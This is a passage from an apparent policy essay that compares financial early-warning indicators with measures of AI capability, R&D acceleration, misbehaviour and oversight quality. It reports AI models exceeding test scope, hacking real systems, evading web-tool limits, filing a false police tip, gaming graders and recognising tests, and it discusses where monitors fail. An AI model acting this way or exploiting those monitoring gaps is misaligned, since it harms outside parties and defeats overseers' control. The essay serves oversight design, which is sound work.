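A public warning might also bring about the event it predicts. If investors learn that a respected model predicts a fall in a currency, they may sell it, and their selling may be enough to make it fall. The model would then appear very accurate. Because of this risk, officials said when the European Union was planning the European Systemic Risk Board that the decision to publish a warning would have to be made case by case. Bussière suggests that the effect could be detected because, if warnings were causing crises, the indicators would start to predict better than before and crises would begin at readings that used to be safe.

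Bussière doubts that many investors follow such models closely enough for this to happen. Keeping warnings secret would reduce the risk further, but they may leak, and an outside analyst can often rebuild the model from public data. A leak would be more alarming than a routine announcement. In an earlier version of Bussière's paper, Bussière and Mulder therefore suggest publishing results frequently, so that investors and governments can adjust gradually as conditions worsen. This seems right for slow-moving measures such as the credit-to-GDP gap, because households cannot repay their mortgages overnight in response to a bad reading. It is less convincing for a bank that depends on overnight loans, because its lenders could all refuse to renew them the morning after a warning.

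A warning about AI could do harm by giving people information they can use. A report that explains how an AI agent got around its restrictions may help someone make another agent do the same. In that case, a monitoring body could publish the fact that a signal occurred and give the technical details only to those who can fix the problem. A report that one company's research is speeding up may make its rivals hurry. Those rivals would react to the fact itself, so the body might have to choose between informing the public and avoiding a race.

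### Risk weights and the output floor

The bank capital ratio is a well-known example of a measure that became a target. Regulators require a bank to hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, almost all loans to companies had the same weight. A bank could therefore sell its safest company loans and keep the riskier ones that paid more interest, without changing its reported capital ratio.

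The second agreement, in 2004, tried to solve this by letting large banks estimate the risks with their own models if supervisors approved the models. This made the weights more sensitive to real differences between loans, but it also gave banks a new way to lower them. Banks with lower risk estimates needed less capital, so they had a reason to choose whichever approved method gave the lowest figure. Different banks' models could give quite different weights to similar loans. Some of this variation came from honest disagreement about risk, which made it harder to challenge the rest.

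In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes international rules on bank capital, introduced an output floor to limit how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. A bank that uses its own models must count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The committee had already added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. A bank with $100 billion of loans therefore needs at least $3 billion of capital, even if its models rate the loans as very safe.

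| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights, averaging 50% | $50 billion | $5.0 billion |
| The bank's own model, averaging 25% | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| The bank's own model with the output floor | $36.25 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | Not used | $3.0 billion |

With the floor in place, the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. But the floor also gives banks less reason to make safe loans, because a bank whose loans really are that safe must hold the same extra capital. The leverage ratio weakens that incentive more, since it treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. Each of the three rules is crude or open to manipulation on its own, but the combination is harder to game because a bank can't easily satisfy all three by manipulating one number.

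An AI regulator could use a similar floor. Suppose a company's own assessment determines how many of its agents' actions a person must review. The regulator could let a favorable assessment reduce that number, but only to a fixed fraction of what a standard outside test would require. The company would still benefit from careful safety work, and the floor would limit the damage from an overoptimistic assessment.

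### Rules for a monitoring system

Any monitoring body should archive its data as first published and test its indicators on those figures. For AI, this means keeping the score, the exact versions of the model and the test, and the raw answers. A model's measured ability can rise months after its release, when users find better tools or instructions for it. If researchers replace the original score with the higher one, the indicator will seem to have given an earlier warning than it did. With the raw answers, they can also recalculate old scores after correcting a marking error, and keep both the original and corrected scores.

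The body should also record what people did after each signal, and what they expected to happen if they did nothing. An entry for a company's AI agents might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| First published reading, 3 March | 14 blocked attempts at prohibited actions per 10,000 tasks |
| Threshold | 10 |
| Reading after corrections | 11 |
| Response and date | Agents lose permission to change files, 5 March |
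| Expected without a response | 20% chance of a failed shutdown order within 30 days |
| Outcome by 4 April | No failed order; attempts to change files continue |

The last line gives some evidence about whether a crisis would have happened without the response. If the agents keep trying to change files after losing permission, the alarm was probably not false. When a signal concerns only minor harm, the company could go further and choose at random which cases get the stronger response. That would remove the bias in the example of the 100 alarms, because the cases that got the response would be no more serious on average than the rest. Doing this would be reckless when the possible harm is severe.

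Designers should set the dates for reviewing an indicator in advance. Without a schedule, they may leave an outdated measure in place for years, or change it after every embarrassing result until it fits past events too closely to predict new ones. A yearly review would suit AI better than the longer intervals common in banking rules, and a major change in how companies build or use AI should prompt an earlier one. When designers replace a measure, they should keep calculating the old one for a while so they can tell whether a fall in the readings came from a change in conditions or from the new formula.

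Keeping several measures also helps, provided they are really different. Drehmann and Yetman's credit gaps often had correlations of around 0.9 with each other, so five of them would provide little more information than one. Schüler and colleagues combined credit with asset prices and report that the result predicted crises better than the credit-to-GDP gap. AI systems could reach the maximum scores on three tests of the same skill at about the same time, whereas a test score, a count of incidents and a survey of how many staff can still do the work by hand are unlikely to fail together.

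Finally, monitors should include some measures that the institutions they watch cannot tune to. A bank can lower its own risk weights but can hardly change a whole country's credit ratio. An AI company can train a model on tasks that resemble a published test, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Monitors can respond by keeping some test questions secret, inspecting random samples of the model's ordinary work, and collecting reports from customers whom the company does not control. Outsiders cannot check the quality of a secret test, so monitors could use each set of questions for a limited time and then publish it with the results. By then, tuning a model to those questions would no longer affect its score on the current test.

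## Measuring AI capability and the speed of AI research

Measures of AI capability are the closest AI equivalent to measures of credit. Growing capability harms nobody by itself, but it makes larger harms possible, much as a credit boom leaves an economy more exposed to a shock. Mehta proposes a "Capability Surge Index" as a counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap. The comparison is also a reason to be cautious about relying on capability measures alone, because Greenwood and colleagues found that credit growth was a weak indicator by itself and a much better one when combined with asset prices.

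### How the time horizon works

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

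For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with a program to score each result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR sets the length of each task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it could not get enough valid times, so it used an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

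log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log<sub>2</sub>(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. More capable systems have a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so log<sub>2</sub>(t) equals α / β. With invented values of 5.6 for α and 0.8 for β, the 50% horizon is 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128 minutes. The same system would have an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes.

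The 50% figure is an average, and a model's success rate can vary greatly from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to the work, so an employee who knows the project might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

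### The newest values and the long end

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

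The measurements are least certain for the longest tasks, which now matter most. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, 31 tasks were at least eight hours long, but it had timed people on only five of them. In May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, again with estimated human times, so the figure of a working week depends partly on the accuracy of those estimates.

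In the January version, the upper end of the confidence interval for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by that factor in a little over four months. If a government planned to act when systems reached a particular horizon, an error of that size could make it four months late.

The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 systems without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees of temperature.

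Uneven units are a serious problem for claims that progress has sped up, because those claims compare the sizes of different steps. They matter less for an ordinary warning threshold. An indicator with uneven units can still have a perfect AUC if its readings before harmful events are all higher than its other readings.

### A benchmark that ran out of range

FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, went from too hard to too easy in about two years. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best score was 2% before OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%, and it was 40.7% at the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that it had reached 94% by September 2026, so even a far more capable system could gain at most six more points. These figures may not all cover exactly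 the same problems.

Economists can estimate a credit trend from decades of data, but a benchmark that lasts two years barely provides a baseline before designers have to replace it. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the systems that do well on it and places all the systems on one scale, so new benchmarks can take over once systems score near the maximum on old ones. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that a point on such an index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work.

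Progress on FrontierMath also surprised forecasters. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was $100 billion in July.

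Forecasts one year ahead did better. In a survey forecasting 2025 results, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. The median was about 13 points too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking. These errors all come from the same surge in progress, so they are weak evidence that the next forecasts will be too low, but they are a better reason not to schedule safeguards by date. A company that expects to need a protection in two years should introduce it when measured capability reaches a set level, in case the need arises in one.

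### Measuring AI's part in AI research

If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, capability could grow faster than people can prepare for it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of this process and its effects. Some come from ordinary business records, such as the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to computers and other capital instead of staff. A rising capital share would suggest that machines are replacing researchers, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company is training larger models. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure is enough and recommend reading several together.

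Companies have mostly relied on asking their staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) criticised this approach in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it asked Anthropic for measures that would give earlier warning.

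A randomised trial can measure how much AI speeds up research without relying on people's impressions. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because no participants worked without AI, the trial measures only how much more useful Fable 5 was than Opus 4.6. It also used a single task with a clear score, and AI systems tend to do best on such tasks.

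Faster work on one task need not mean faster research. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, they would finish projects at most twice as fast. Counts of code can therefore mislead, although METR's researchers disagree about how much. Kwa analyzed what Anthropic's coding figures imply about research speed, and noted that others at METR did not share the analysis's assumptions or conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. Any measure of AI's share in research therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how fast the results are improving.

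### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure both is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, headcount and AI use, and forecasts for a future model. METR had this access because Anthropic offered it, and took no payment.

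METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

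The figure of 1.9 depends on how the scores are analysed, and other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and rose when METR added recent internal models. The estimate could change again as more data arrive, just as the latest reading of the credit-to-GDP gap can.

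Other measures give mixed evidence of a change in the trend. OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text show a break, but two capability indices do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

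Anthropic redacted from the public a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that confidential details might speed up its competitors. This concern is plausible because a rival could copy a method that works. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

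### A threshold of two

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help with biological weapons or automate research, at which a company has promised to take stronger precautions. Companies usually test whether a model is still below the threshold. A model that fails an easy test probably is below it, but once a model passes every test, the tests can no longer show how far it is from the threshold. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, cites an Anthropic document in which the company reported that its models were close to passing all its tests of AI research ability. Anthropic had to rely on other evidence, including a survey in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x.

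One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates progress, roughly by doubling its pace. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

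METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR judged from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its stock market listing. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on observations of current models.

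The company's policy allows for this because the threshold applies to expected as well as observed acceleration. Acting on a forecast makes sense for an early warning, since waiting until the doubling is certain would use up most of the lead time. But outsiders can't check a forecast until afterwards, and a company under commercial pressure could just as easily forecast 1.9, which is below the threshold, as 2.1.

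The August wording is also hard to apply, because no available measure could distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The answer also depends on whether the threshold covers total progress or only AI's contribution. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration to 1.9, its own contribution was only about 1.7, so total progress might have crossed a threshold that AI's contribution had not. A company could avoid much of this argument by publishing its estimate with a range and starting its preparations once the upper end of the range reaches the threshold.

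### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Lead time | Range | Revisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark | Unknown, since no score has preceded a catastrophe | About two years for FrontierMath | Epoch AI raised the 2025 OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication | Low |
| Time horizon | Shorter when companies keep their best models internal | Needs ever longer tasks | A new suite, and a correction in March 2026 | One to two weeks and about 1,000 runs per system, plus the timing of people |
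| Growth of a capability index | Shows a change only after several new models | Long, if new benchmarks keep arriving | Large, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on method | Low with public scores, high with internal ones |
| Staff survey | Short, but quick to repeat | No fixed limit | Answers depend on wording | Low |
| Randomised trial | Short, because each trial takes time to run | Ends when the task becomes too easy | Few for a fixed task | High |
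| Company records | Probably the longest | Wide | Depends on accounting | Low for the company, but outsiders often lack access |

Delay is especially harmful for the time horizon. METR mostly publishes values for public models, and it may test a new release late or not at all. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the public figure is almost one doubling behind. The company's internal records would give earlier warning, but the company has the most to lose from a bad reading. A monitoring body could use an index of internal and public models as its regular measure and pay for occasional randomised trials to check it.

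### Does growing capability mean growing danger?

Researchers disagree about whether growth in AI capability can be benign, like some credit booms, and part of the dispute is whether it is as fast as the charts suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. For matching models, the benchmark-based time horizon at 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading models of 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central figure implies about 12 minutes.

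Other tests on real work also show a gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and the best two scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and they still fell short of the standard for an employee. METR's update also included some open-ended tasks. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

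These results are good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do across a whole job, but weaker evidence of safety. A system that cannot plan a research project may still be very good at a well-specified task such as finding weaknesses in software. Some of the work that employees give to AI may also be impossible for anyone, which would make the internal horizons look too short. Naam discusses this objection.

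The disagreement is also about what faster progress would do. Mowshowitz expects that a rapid takeover of AI research by AI would go very badly and probably kill everyone. Chan and colleagues are less certain. More capable systems could make fewer errors, help people check other systems, and free researchers to spend more time on oversight. They could also produce work faster than anyone can review it, or results that nobody understands. METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold yet posed little risk, which supports the idea that a high reading can be harmless for a while.

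Capability may still be a better guide to loss of control than credit is to banking crises. More than a third of banking crises came without a red zone, but people are unlikely to lose control of a system too weak to resist them. Low capability would therefore be fairly reassuring, if the tests could be trusted, though high capability would be much less useful for predicting when harm might come. Low capability would not rule out the shared failures that Hacker and colleagues describe, because these can happen with quite ordinary models.

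As with a credit boom, anyone who considers growth in AI capability benign should have to show that safety is keeping up. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies measure how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. They suspect that safety research will be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. If a company found that AI had doubled the pace of its capabilities research but sped up its safety research by only 10%, it would have a much stronger reason to slow down than the doubling alone would give it.

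## Measuring misbehaviour, incidents and the quality of human oversight

Capability tests measure what an AI system could do if it misbehaved. The measures most directly related to loss of control cover what systems do without permission and how quickly people notice and stop them. These measures are easy to misread because a rise can mean either more harm or better measurement.

| Measure | What monitors count | Denominator | What a rise could mean |
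|---|---|---|---|
| Test rate | Test runs with unwanted behaviour | All runs of that test | Worse behaviour, or a more revealing test |
| Incident rate | Unauthorised actions that affect real systems | Tasks in which such an action was possible | More harm, or better detection and reporting |
| Share reviewed | Tasks that a person or a monitor checked | All tasks | Better coverage, or hastier checks |
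| Time to detect | Days from the action to its discovery | Discovered incidents only | Slower oversight, or a successful search for old cases |
| Time to correct | Days from discovery to a working fix | Discovered incidents only | Slower repairs, or harder problems |

### Rates in tests

Misbehaviour rates from tests have the clearest denominator, because testers know how many runs they made. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so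 few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

The number also depends on whether testers count actions or runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported 19 actions aimed at hacking outsiders during the UK testing. Counting actions gives more weight to runs in which a model keeps trying, while counting runs doesn't show how far the model went in each one. Either count can serve as an indicator if testers use the same one every time.

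Companies publish similar rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed one test 0.8% of the time, down from 25% for the older Opus 4.5. On another test, in which testers supplied the beginning of the model's response, it behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The newer model did better on both tests, but neither result means much by itself.

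The same card reports that automated monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). The share of tasks affected could be much higher. An agent that needs 200 completions per task could stay just under that rate and still misbehave in almost 2% of its tasks.

Tests can also miss a problem completely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations that a configuration error had connected to the internet. In a September assessment, it said its pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The audits had covered the same model, so the new figure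 reflected a better test rather than a change in behaviour.

### Why a good result may not reassure

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. This weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that does not recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models often recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9%, while a failure still raises it to 31%.

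The problem is worse for an indicator tracked over several years. If each new model is better at recognising tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour can fall while the real rate stays the same or rises. In the worst case, readings would be lowest just before harmful events, and the indicator's AUC would be below 0.5. In Anthropic's new exercise, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but the company is cautious about how far that improvement carries over to real systems. A sensible rule would treat a failed test as an alarm but never allow a safeguard to be removed only because a model passed.

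### An indicator measured during training

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a model's aims more directly. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception and related dangers. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

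The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

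gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

The gap is positive if the model follows the preferences of the grader, negative if it follows those of the leadership, and zero if it follows neither. The documents had to include both parties because, if they had mentioned only the grader, a model disposed to please users might have inferred that users shared the grader's taste. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three.

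They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the gap changed much less. In a separate test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

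| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A measure like this could give a long lead time, because developers would see it rise before releasing the model and could return to an earlier version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports, for example, that in February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one.

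The gap is still only a candidate indicator, because the trend comes from one training run and was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Nobody has yet shown that models with a larger gap go on to cause more incidents. An experiment by Anthropic makes such a link more plausible. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox (a closed computing environment) and attacked other organisations' systems. The comparison models misbehaved less. To test the indicator, companies would have to record the gap for each new model before release and compare it with later incidents. They would also have to avoid training models to reduce the gap, or Goodhart's law would apply.

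### Incidents and their denominators

Real incidents are more convincing than staged ones but harder to express as a rate. Anthropic found the first three of its cyber incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. In the most serious, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. A fourth incident, from January, was found in August in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review, and found no other case as severe.

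Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 even though the number of known incidents rose from three to four. btw.media warns against calculating a failure rate even from the smaller total, because those runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a system could have reached something outside its task, broken down by model and type of work.

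Severity scores can also change after publication. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September the company thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and been reckless, and it regretted basing strong claims about Claude's beliefs on its own statements. Monitors should therefore archive the first severity score too. Scores will probably be more stable if they depend on acts rather than motives. Anthropic's alignment researchers similarly recommend looking for concrete failures such as altered records, hidden code changes and mislabelled transcripts.

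Counts also depend on willingness to report. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of cases from the previous six months, including attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). The company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If it publishes 12 reports in the next six months, the new process may well be the main reason for the increase. Comparing minor and severe cases offers a partial check. Severe cases are harder to overlook, so a rise confined to minor ones would probably come from better reporting.

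A company that reports no incidents may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may have kept quiet. In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news coverage, so they were unlikely to include the case before September.

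### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further actions by Claude on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. In the four kinds of case it describes, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cyber incidents.

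Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about a killing to a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

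Suppose a monitoring body had been tracking three measures at the time.

| Date | Incident rate | Detection delay | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July: Claude sends the tip | No change | No value | None |
| 28 September: Anthropic discovers it | July's count rises by one | 72 days | Provisional |
| 7 October: the police learn of it | No change | 81 days for those affected | Police confirm that nobody followed the tip |
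| 9 October: Anthropic publishes | Outsiders can correct July's count | 83 days for the public | Outsiders can question the score |

(Anthropic gives 8 October as the date on which it shared the finding with the police.)

For ten weeks, neither the incident rate nor the average detection delay would have included the tip, since an incident's delay is unknown until someone finds it. Once the tip was found, its detection delay would have been the most informative of the three, because it measured a weakness in oversight that could hide worse events. Anthropic responded to that weakness by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A threshold for detection delay would have triggered an alert earlier, in August, when the company found the January cyber incident about seven months after it happened.

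A severity score that counts only prohibited actions, like the one proposed earlier for loss of control, might not have registered the tip at all. Anthropic's instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The score needs a category for actions that the operators would clearly have forbidden if they had thought of them. Clearer instructions would also help, because investigators could then tell whether a model broke a rule. Since the summer, Anthropic has asked its testing partners to tell models not to use the internet instead of telling them that they have no access to it.

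### Is anyone watching?

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can estimate how common a behaviour is, but it often misses rare events. If a company reviews a random 5% of runs and ten contain a serious violation, it has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. These changes may well raise its incident count, which should not by itself cause alarm.

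Reviewing a high share of activity is of little value if the reviews are poor. During an overhaul in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use. Monitoring bodies could ask companies what share of these dismissals a second reviewer overturns.

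Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three main cyber incidents and reported that its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the test was not out-of-sample. The same limitation applies to the tools that blocked every case in the October report.

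Staged violations would make a fairer test. An outside team could insert 100 of them into a company's ordinary activity without telling the people who run the monitors, then record how many were caught within an hour, a day and a week. The team would also know about the violations nobody found, so it could calculate the share of all violations caught by each deadline. The runs in Anthropic's cyber incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an alarm within an hour would have left time to prevent much of the harm.

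Two independent reviews of the same records can give a rough estimate of how many real incidents both missed. Suppose the first review finds 20 incidents and the second finds 15, ten of them also found by the first. The second review has found half of the first review's incidents. If it found half of all incidents, there are 30 in total. The two reviews found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviews tend to miss the same kind of incident, as two monitors that rely on the model's reasoning probably would.

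### Do small incidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that behind every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would prevent large ones. The records of aviation and nuclear power only partly support this conclusion.

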